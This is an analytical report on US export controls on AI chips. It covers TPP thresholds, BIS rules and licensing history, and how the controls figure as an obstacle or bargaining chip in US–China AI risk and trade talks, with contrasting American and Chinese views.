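# Chip export controls as an obstacle and bargaining chip in US–China AI talks

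## What the United States controls and what the two governments discuss

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory those chips need and the machines that make them. These controls began in October 2022, and the US government justifies them on national security grounds. The two governments have since started to discuss the dangers of AI, including the risk that criminals or terrorists obtain powerful models. China wants to discuss the controls. American officials have mostly refused to do so in AI safety talks, but they have loosened and tightened the controls during trade negotiations. The dispute is about whether the United States should keep the controls out of the safety talks, ease them to help the talks along, or exchange some of them for safety commitments.

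### The chips and who makes them

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. Training a model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. Running the trained model to answer users' requests is called inference. Both require multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire writes that a chip's usefulness depends on how many calculations it completes per second and how fast data moves on and off it. Training requires both to be high, while inference often depends more on how fast data moves.

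Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, requires many chips working together. One H200, a strong chip from the American company Nvidia, performs just under 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second and would need about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand H200s would need about a month at full speed, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The computing power behind frontier training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, by McGuire's figures, so developers keep buying more chips as well as better ones. In June 2025 the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 H100s (the H200's predecessor), 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Export policy therefore has to account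 for the number of chips as well as their quality, because a country with weaker chips can close part of the gap by using more of them, if it can make or buy enough.

China has trouble making enough AI chips because American and allied companies dominate the hardest steps in production. Nvidia and other American firms lead in chip design, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator and supplies it with data, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Japan's Tokyo Electron and three American companies, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, sell much of the other equipment chip factories need.

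A shortage at any one of these steps holds up the rest. McGuire writes that in late 2025 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. He also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei, China's main designer of accelerators, would have as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators, because of a shortage of HBM. McGuire defends the controls, and he joined the Biden administration as it was preparing them. The consultancy Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* mentions higher projections, of 700,000 or more finished accelerators that year, that include the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC through front companies.

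### How a control works

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, so a company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China must first apply to BIS. For most such chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless they find strong reason to grant it. Since January 2026, BIS has used a milder standard, case-by-case review, for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

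BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only with a licence. The first Trump administration added Huawei in 2019, to little effect. Suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports, according to The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy. In 2020 the Commerce Department turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. The rule covers TSMC, so Washington can stop the Taiwanese company from making chips for a Chinese customer.

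These controls can change quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises them, allows BIS to amend the rules without prior notice or public comment. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's best chips in August 2022 and with the weaker H20 in April 2025. Officials can easily use such a restriction in a negotiation, but the other side knows they can reimpose it just as easily after lifting it.

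To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers allow more operations a second but less precision, and multiplying by the bit length puts the two on one scale. Where a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, and the Institute for Progress gives 296 trillion for the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the rules:

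- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368, about half of it

NVIDIA's H200 page lists 3,958 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros, and TPP excludes this saving.

Some writers put the H200 at nine or ten times the legal limit, probably because they measure it against a second, lower threshold. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose scholars had urged chip controls before 2022, says officials added this threshold because they feared that Chinese companies would buy large numbers of chips just under 4,800. A flat cut to 1,600 would also have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips, so BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres and roughly indicates how modern the chip is. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600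 or more also needs a full licence if its density is 5.92 or higher. For chips of intermediate density, a lighter, expedited licence requirement begins at a TPP of 2,400, just above the H20's 2,368.

The current rules came in three rounds. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered accelerators, supercomputers and chipmaking tools bound for China, tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed legal because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought those chips under the controls in October 2023. It also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to the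 foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In CSET's example, BIS would probably refuse an H100 to Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but allow one to a French company's subsidiary there. The December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools made outside the United States, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands, which had agreed in January 2023 to follow the American lead. Until a rule of November 2026, Chinese companies remained largely free to use controlled chips over a network without importing them (remote access).

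In its 2022 rule, BIS justified the controls by citing military and police uses: designing nuclear weapons and missiles, speeding up battlefield decisions, and mass surveillance. McGuire describes the goal more broadly, as making the American advantage in AI as large as possible. In a negotiation, China could in principle offer guarantees against a particular military use, though they would be hard to check. It could not address the broader goal with a promise about safety, because no such promise can replace a lead in computing power.

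### Two channels

The two governments can discuss chips in trade talks or in AI risk talks. The trade talks already cover export controls, along with tariffs, farm goods and minerals. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for several rare-earth materials, which threatened car and chip production abroad. Both sides suspended some of their export controls in the truce that followed. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026), says the trade dispute has since shifted from tariffs to export controls on both sides.

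AI risk talks are government-to-government discussions of the dangers of AI. They have a much thinner record: one round in 2024, then nothing after the second Trump administration took office, until the two leaders agreed in May 2026 to resume. The separation is also weaker in practice than on paper. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the economic negotiations for Washington and is also its representative in the planned AI dialogue, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and the trade teams of both countries had discussed AI before the May summit. The presidents' own meetings feed both channels. The main dates are these:

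- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to open government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first round of AI risk talks, where the Chinese side objects to American restrictions.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2025, Geneva: trade negotiators meet after a spring of rising tariffs.
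- June 2025, London: trade negotiators meet again, with rare earths in dispute.
- 30 October 2025, Busan, South Korea: Donald Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to resume the AI talks.
- September 2026, Washington: Trump receives Xi, and the two sides extend the truce to 10 January 2027.
- 13 November 2026, by video: a new bilateral Board of Trade holds its first meeting.
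- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet for the third time in the year, three days after Washington announced the remote-access rule.

Another meeting was due at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Linkage, bargaining chips and the views in dispute

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. For example, Beijing could agree to discuss the testing of dangerous models only after Washington eased its chip controls, or Washington could offer to sell more chips in return for Chinese safety rules.

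A bargaining chip is a weapon, programme or restriction that a government creates or keeps partly so that it can give it up in a negotiation. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking tools, which Washington imposes to hold back Chinese production, from "transactional" ones, such as the limits on chip-design software that it imposed and then withdrew during the 2025 trade fight. It can be hard even for the government imposing a control to say which kind it is. In July 2025, while reversing the ban on the H20, American officials said for the first time that they had always meant it as a bargaining chip.

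Five views compete over what to do with the controls:

- Many American officials and legislators hold that the controls protect national security and are not negotiable.
- Chinese officials and scholars answer that Washington cannot expect cooperation on AI while it cuts China off from the hardware.
- The second Trump administration has in practice treated chips as goods to trade, and has eased or tightened sales as its wider bargaining with Beijing required.
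- Others would give up controls only for a safety agreement that each side can verify, which means check for itself that the other is keeping.
- Still others think that the two governments can make progress on shared dangers while leaving chips aside.

Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact. Does denying chips to China make Beijing more or less willing to cooperate? How much does Beijing still value American chips, given that it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones? How far can a US president lift controls when Congress and US allies also have a say? Did the weapons programmes that Washington and Moscow used as bargaining chips in the Cold War lead to the agreements their defenders promised? What terms would keep an exchange of chips for safety commitments from failing, when chips are hard to take back once shipped and a government can quickly drop its commitments?

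## The American view that chip controls are not negotiable

Many of the officials who built the chip controls believe Washington may explain them to Beijing but should never bargain over them. They expect advanced AI to shape military power, and they see computing power as the main thing a country needs to build advanced AI. So they consider a powerful chip sold to China closer to a weapon than to an ordinary export, and they do not think Chinese purchases of American farm goods or promises about AI safety can make up for the sale.

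### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the first public version of this view in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Under Washington's previous approach, which Sullivan called a "sliding scale", the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips. In those technologies, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

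Under a sliding scale, American officials regularly have something to offer in negotiations, because each new generation of chips frees an older one for sale. Sullivan's rule leaves them nothing to offer, since selling China any useful chip would narrow the American lead.

A month later Sullivan began to speak of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a short list of technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he said the controls covered only technology that "could tilt the military balance", and he rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". This restraint seems to conflict with the earlier call for a lead without limit, but Sullivan reconciled the two in an interview with The Wire China in early 2026. He said the United States should stay as far ahead as it can in the restricted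 technologies, but that these include only high-end technology with deep national security uses, while chips for games and consumer electronics stay on sale. He added that the small yard also signaled to Beijing that Washington could escalate and was choosing not to, so China should be careful about how sharply it retaliated.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the set of restricted technologies did not stay small. Officials also described biotechnology and clean energy as national security matters, and Washington has put more than a thousand Chinese firms on the Entity List since 2022. The first rule treated 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres. If Triolo is right, the doctrine becomes harder to defend as a whole, because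 a government can more easily call a handful of technologies non-negotiable than whole supply chains.

### How Biden's officials answered Beijing

Chinese officials repeatedly asked for relief from the controls in 2023 and 2024. In an April 2023 speech, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had said the United States would not compromise on its security concerns, "even when they force trade-offs with our economic interests" (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*). When she visited Beijing that July, her hosts asked her to loosen export controls and remove tariffs, according to the research centre ICAS (2023). Her public answer was softer than her speech, promising channels for Chinese complaints and saying Washington might "possibly in some situations respond to unintended consequences" (McDonald, *Yellen says Biden administration might ease curbs on tech exports to China*, 2023).

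Some Republicans in Congress objected to even discussing chip controls with China. On 31 July 2023 Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo might agree to a working group with China on the controls. Representatives Mike Gallagher, Michael McCaul and Young Kim and Senator Bill Hagerty protested in a letter to her dated 18 August, published by Senator Hagerty's office (2023). They wrote that export control policy "should not be up for negotiation, period", and that China had for years "dangled working groups" before American officials as though a meeting were a concession. They asked Raimondo to declare before her trip that the controls were non-negotiable and that Beijing should expect more of them.

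Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was willing to share information about export controls with China but not to negotiate over them. She and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, set up an "export control enforcement information exchange", which the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* describes as a way to reduce misunderstanding of American policy. Chinese leaders then asked her to reduce controls on technology with possible military uses and to withdraw an order restricting American investment. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters, according to McDonald's *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (2023). "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." The same day, she raised AI safety as a possible area of cooperation and reported "some receptivity".

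Secretary of State Antony Blinken did much the same in Beijing in April 2024. In *Secretary Antony J. Blinken With Steve Inskeep of NPR* (2024), he said the United States would not sell things "that could be turned against us". Asked whether the controls were bound to choke off China's growth as well, he replied that the vast majority of chips were still available, citing a new Huawei laptop with an Intel processor. On the same trip, he and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold the first AI risk talks.

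Before those talks opened in Geneva in May, a senior American official applied the doctrine to them, saying "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) records that the official also ruled out joint research but called a channel on the dangers of AI worthwhile. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council co-led the American delegation, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Former officials have described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the chip controls. The Chinese delegates were therefore facing one of the Americans who knew most about the controls, and they protested against American "restrictions and pressure" even though Washington had refused to negotiate, as PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reported.

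In the last exchange of this kind under Biden, a telephone call in October 2024, Wang Wentao complained about American chip policy and said it was "particularly necessary to clarify national security boundaries" in trade, according to GPS Daily's *China says raised serious concerns with US over trade curbs*. Raimondo repeated that national security was not negotiable. Yet Yellen had said in Beijing that April that the two governments should keep discussing how each defines national security in economic matters, and had promised "no surprises". Biden's officials were willing to discuss where the boundary lay and why, but not to move it in return for something.

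Sullivan restated the position in 2025, after he had left office and the second Trump administration had begun trading away controls. He told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

### Whether a security measure can have a price

One argument for the doctrine is that a control justified by military danger loses its justification once Washington offers to trade it away. In a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan wrote that China has no "meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so advances by Chinese companies reach the armed forces. This is why the controls cover sales to civilian firms. If the United States then lifts a control in return for rare earths, it implies that the danger was never serious, or that it will accept the danger in exchange for minerals. Either implication supports an old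 Chinese accusation that the United States uses the controls for economic leverage. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that other countries, "particularly China", make this accusation and that Washington has consistently denied it.

The claim that chip controls are not negotiable was never fully convincing. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan said that the controls on Russia had forced the country to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that such controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. He was talking about Russia, but any country harmed by such controls will make concessions to have them removed.

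Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects the military justification for the controls, calling it "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the Chinese military will get the computing power it wants whether or not China can buy the H20, and that the controls are really about commercial competition. Triolo adds that the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 rules, and that there is no evidence of any military gaining a decisive new capability from a generative AI model. His criticism of the missing analysis is fair, but the missing evidence matters less because Sullivan's argument is about what AI will do for armed forces, and a government that waited for battlefield proof would act too late. Ball's point about the H20 also applies better to small military projects than to frontier training, which needs tens of thousands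 of chips.

A deeper problem is that the argument rules out trading security for something else, such as farm exports, but not giving up one source of security to gain a larger one. Governments did this throughout the Cold War when they bargained away weapons they had called vital. Defenders of the doctrine therefore need to show that chips are different.

Concessions on chip controls differ in some ways from concessions in arms control. Licensing chips to a rival adds to the rival's strength, whereas scrapping a missile only reduces a country's own. Arms treaties also usually limited the same kind of weapon on both sides, so each could count what the other had given up, whereas a deal that traded chips for safety commitments would exchange hardware for promises about conduct. And because chips have many civilian uses, China would gain from them even if it kept every promise it made.

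These differences are good reasons for Washington to demand large concessions and careful terms, but not for refusing every deal. Only the goal of the largest possible lead comes close to justifying that. Sullivan defends the lead as a means to security, so his reasoning would favour an agreement that made Americans safer than the extra lead did. To rule out every exchange, a defender of the doctrine has to add that China will not accept any commitment of that value, or that the United States could not verify China's compliance.

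Sullivan's experience in office offers some support for this. He told The Wire China that it took a year, from the Woodside summit to the one in Lima, to persuade Beijing to affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a statement he calls "the lowest of low hanging fruit". If even that took a year, a binding limit on AI development looks unlikely. But the Biden administration was offering no chips in return, so the episode is weak evidence of what Beijing would agree to if chips were part of the bargain.

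### Allies and the next demand

Sullivan said in 2023 that allies had joined the controls "consistent with their own security concerns". The doctrine's defenders can therefore argue that Washington has no right to trade the controls away for its own benefit. On this argument, Dutch and Japanese companies gave up Chinese customers for the common defence, and American farmers or carmakers would gain from those losses if Washington gave up the controls in a trade deal.

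The allies' motives were more mixed than this suggests. The United States acted alone in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed after months of reluctance. One person familiar with the later negotiations told The Wire China that Raimondo was "very willing to pressure them, threaten them". Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, says Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI. He adds that the Japanese government accepted the lost profits because it could not accept a conflict with the United States. Allies who joined under pressure might welcome an end to the controls, but they would be much harder to recruit a second time. That would be a serious problem if China broke its side of a deal and Washington wanted the controls back.

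A related fear is that one concession leads to demands for more. The 2023 Republican letter makes this point about working groups, and Sullivan makes it about rare earths. He argues that the Trump administration, by repeatedly calling its need for Chinese rare earths a fatal weakness, taught Beijing that it "holds the high cards" and can threaten to withhold them again whenever it likes.

Refusing to negotiate over the chip controls did not stop Chinese pressure either. China announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, three days before Yellen arrived in July 2023. Triolo blames the chip controls for the later escalation, saying they drove Beijing to build the licensing system it applied to rare earths in April 2025. Sullivan calls the gallium and germanium restrictions "quite manageable" and blames the escalation on Trump's tariffs, which reached 145 percent.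 The timing supports Sullivan on what triggered the rare-earth controls, since they came during the tariff fight and two and a half years after the first chip rule. But Triolo says Beijing had been preparing the licensing system since 2022, so the chip controls may help explain why it was ready.

### Chips that stay sold

If an agreement collapsed, BIS could restore a licence requirement overnight but could not recover chips already delivered to China. Those chips would keep running, and models trained on them would remain in use even after the chips wore out. Liza Tobin, who was China director at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, made a version of this argument when Washington reversed its ban on the H20 in 2025. She told The Wire China that China wants to make all its own AI chips but cannot yet do so, and that the sales give it "a bridge" until it can. Saif Khan, who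 helped design the Biden controls, said that selling unlimited numbers of a weakened version of Nvidia's B300 would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for the weaker chips by buying more of them.

This argument for the doctrine holds up best, but its strength depends on what Washington offers. Khan objected to unlimited sales. If Washington released a fixed number of chips in stages, it would risk only the batches already shipped, and those would lose some of their value as newer chips came out. It could also allow remote access, which an American provider can switch off, although China would keep any model it had already trained. The argument applies most strongly to chipmaking machines, because a factory can use them to produce new chips for years.

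### A policy and not a law

No law requires a president to treat the chip controls as non-negotiable. Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead replaced the earlier sliding scale, and a later administration can change the policy again. Biden's officials disagreed about where to set the limits. According to The Wire China, Raimondo's department proposed during the 2023 revision to let Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House overruled it. In December 2024, Raimondo said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

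The Biden administration also made at least one trade involving export controls. In their August 2023 letter, Republicans complained that the State Department was considering taking a Chinese police forensic institute off the Entity List to get talks on fentanyl. The Commerce Department removed it that November, when Xi agreed to resume cooperation against the drug. The institute had been listed over human rights abuses, not AI chips. Still, the case shows that "we don't negotiate on matters of national security" did not describe everything the government did with its export controls.

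The second Trump administration has gone much further, lifting the H20 ban and then licensing the H200. Sullivan says this surprised him because he had expected Trump to keep and refine the restrictions. The sliding scale has also returned to the debate. Triolo favours a version with clear performance limits, which would keep American companies in the Chinese market and withhold only the most advanced chips.

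The doctrine still has supporters in both parties in 2026. Sullivan says the H200 "should be inside the yard" and claims a "pretty strong bipartisan consensus" on the point, citing House proposals that Republicans championed and Democrats supported. Even the Trump administration's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls out of the September 2026 talks with China. But these examples don't show full agreement with Sullivan. Greer was setting the agenda for one round of talks, on behalf of a government that allows H200 sales to China. The House proposals are aimed at sales of powerful chips to Chinese companies, and a legislator could support them and still accept relaxing the controls in exchange for safety commitments that the United States could check.

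## The Chinese view that chip controls block cooperation

Chinese officials argue that the United States cannot expect help with the dangers of AI while it denies China the hardware that AI runs on. They have made this point in China's own governance initiative, at summits, at the United Nations and in the Geneva talks. How far it obstructs cooperation depends on what they are demanding. The mildest form is a protest, in which Beijing objects to the chip controls but carries on with the discussion. Beijing could go further and insist that the controls be an agenda item, expecting an answer. The strongest form is a precondition, in which Beijing refuses to talk or to sign anything until Washington eases the controls. The official Chinese statements from October 2023 to September 2026 are mostly protests, and none of the main ones sets a precondition.

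### The Global AI Governance Initiative and Woodside

The United States announced its second round of chip export controls on 17 October 2023. The next day, China's commerce ministry urged it to drop them immediately and accused it of "unilateral bullying tactics", according to the state-run Global Times. That same day, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for how countries should develop and regulate AI.

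Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about safety. It calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping them under human control and working together against misuse by terrorists and criminals. In one paragraph on access to the technology, China says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

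The Initiative is a protest in general language and mentions neither the United States nor chips. Chinese officials made the target clearer when they described it as a strong objection to "certain countries' technological monopoly", Global Times reported. However, the foreign ministry's own summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), includes the opposition to "exclusive groups" but omits the sentence on supply chains. Officials are more likely to have had the 2022 controls in mind than the new American rules issued a day earlier, since they probably needed more than a day to draft the Initiative. China also circulated the text to every member state as an official United Nations document.

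Xi was more direct with Biden at Woodside four weeks later. He said that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He called the stifling of Chinese technology an attempt to contain China and deprive its people of their "right to development", and he asked for "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that he pressed Biden to lift export controls on sensitive equipment. According to ICAS (2023), Biden answered that the United States would keep preventing others from using advanced American technology against US security.

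Xi's request for specific action went beyond protest and made the controls an item for discussion between the two presidents. But he did not make them a condition for AI talks. In the same meeting, he called AI an area of common interest and agreed to open those talks, and the Chinese account does not link that agreement to his request on sanctions.

### Two accounts of Geneva

The US and China held their first talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published separate accounts. The Chinese readout appeared on the WeChat account of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, whose director-general, Yang Tao, led the Chinese delegation. The newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced it in Chinese and English. One sentence concerns the controls, saying that China "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. The word translated as "pressure", *daya*,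 is closer to "suppression", and "stern stance" is a standard phrase in Chinese diplomatic protests. The rest of the readout is friendly, describing the exchange as professional and constructive and ending with both sides recognising that AI brings opportunities and risks.

The White House did not mention chips or export controls. In *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Watson wrote that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout omits that complaint, so each government reported only its own objection. Watson also described the meeting as about "AI risk and safety", which leaves little room for export policy, while the Chinese called it an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

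RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, interprets the "stern stance" as a reference to export controls and predicts that they will remain a sore point in later talks. The phrase may cover more than chips. PBS noted that Biden had also signed an order in August 2023 restricting American investment in Chinese AI.

The readout clearly shows that China protested the controls. It is also weak evidence that China treated them as an agenda item. According to the Chinese text, the two sides discussed AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern to each side". Chinese officials could have raised the controls under that last heading without the Americans having to agree that the subject belonged in the talks.

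The makeup of China's delegation suggests that Beijing did not expect to bargain over chips. It sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, but the readout does not list China's Ministry of Commerce, whose minister, Wang Wentao, raised export controls with Gina Raimondo. A government hoping to negotiate over chips would probably have sent that ministry.

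### The complaint at the United Nations and in Shanghai

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries develop and use AI. It calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems, a phrase China can cite against controls that treat buyers differently by country. But the resolution does not mention export controls, excludes military AI, and encourages countries to transfer technology only "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves a supplier free to refuse. The United States supported the resolution, which did not require it to give anything up on chips.

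*China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke to reporters that day, thanking the United States for its "positive role" and saying he hoped for closer cooperation on AI. He then attacked a proposed Treasury rule limiting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu said the rule would divide the world over AI standards and regulation, and he called on Washington to lift such sanctions. He was objecting to limits on investment, but his reasoning that countries unable to share technology will end up writing separate rules for it applies equally to chip controls.

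Xi repeated the objection at his last meeting with Biden, in Lima that November. He said that major powers do not pursue "small courtyards with high walls", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Biden Xi Talk Chip Export Controls in Final Meeting* (2024). He was answering Sullivan's "small yard, high fence". The objection again did not prevent an agreement, since he and Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons at the same meeting.

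Xi spoke in more general terms when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he said that AI must always remain under human control, then immediately warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and against any country putting its own security before everyone else's. He named no country or product, and he asked for less than he had at Woodside. But he put the warning in the part of the speech about safety, alongside misuse and loss of control, so he was treating the abuse of security arguments as a problem for AI governance to solve as well as a trade dispute.

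China did not publicly mention chips when the two governments discussed AI again that September. After trade talks in New York on 20 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported only that the teams had also discussed AI. A short news item is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators said in private, especially as the same people were discussing trade. Eight days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue the AI dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo did not use "fairness" to demand access to chips, though Beijing could later do so.

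### Why Chinese officials and scholars connect chips with safety

One Chinese argument is that the controls are meant to contain China, so safety rules from Washington may have the same purpose. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. Thorbecke (2026) explains in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Chinese officials have seen Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, and fear it will use "AI safety" in the same way.

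An essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, reinforced this fear in September 2026. Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and said that a global one would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). From Beijing's perspective, accepting this combination would mean agreeing to stay behind, because both countries would slow down while only the US could buy the best chips. Guo condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

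Amodei does not speak for the US government, and Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. But American officials have also given Beijing reasons for suspicion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". He also said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Researchers at Fudan University see this as an ambition to write the rules for everyone. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is also grounds for suspicion, since a government with that aim would have reason to prefer safety rules that slowed China more than the United States.

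The containment argument is reasonable when a proposed rule would limit how large a model a country may train or which models its companies may release. It is much weaker against a hotline for AI accidents or a shared list of forbidden cyberattacks, because neither would hold back Chinese AI. Beijing has accepted some measures of this kind. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports a White House announcement that the two governments agreed at the September summit on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

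Another argument is that Washington cannot treat China as a partner in managing AI risk while trying to deny it technology. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a moderate version of this argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that Washington wants to discuss the risks of frontier AI but increasingly regards China's frontier AI as a threat in itself, and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. Xiao thinks politics is a greater obstacle than technology. Experts from both countries already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings, but official progress needs "a minimum level of mutual confidence". Researchers also need to know that joining such discussions will not make it harder for them to travel or work abroad.

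Xiao also criticizes Beijing, which has asked for technical discussion free of politics but has not published a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue. This has left the Americans to propose many of the topics. Chinese authorities also added to the distrust when a national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

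The partner-or-target argument is wrong if it means that chip controls make cooperation impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear dominance and still signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines. Xiao does not claim that cooperation is impossible either, and proposes emergency contacts, shared testing methods and joint work against AI-enabled crime while the rivalry continues. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao asked Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance as containment. The argument is more plausible as a claim that controls make cooperation harder and slower.

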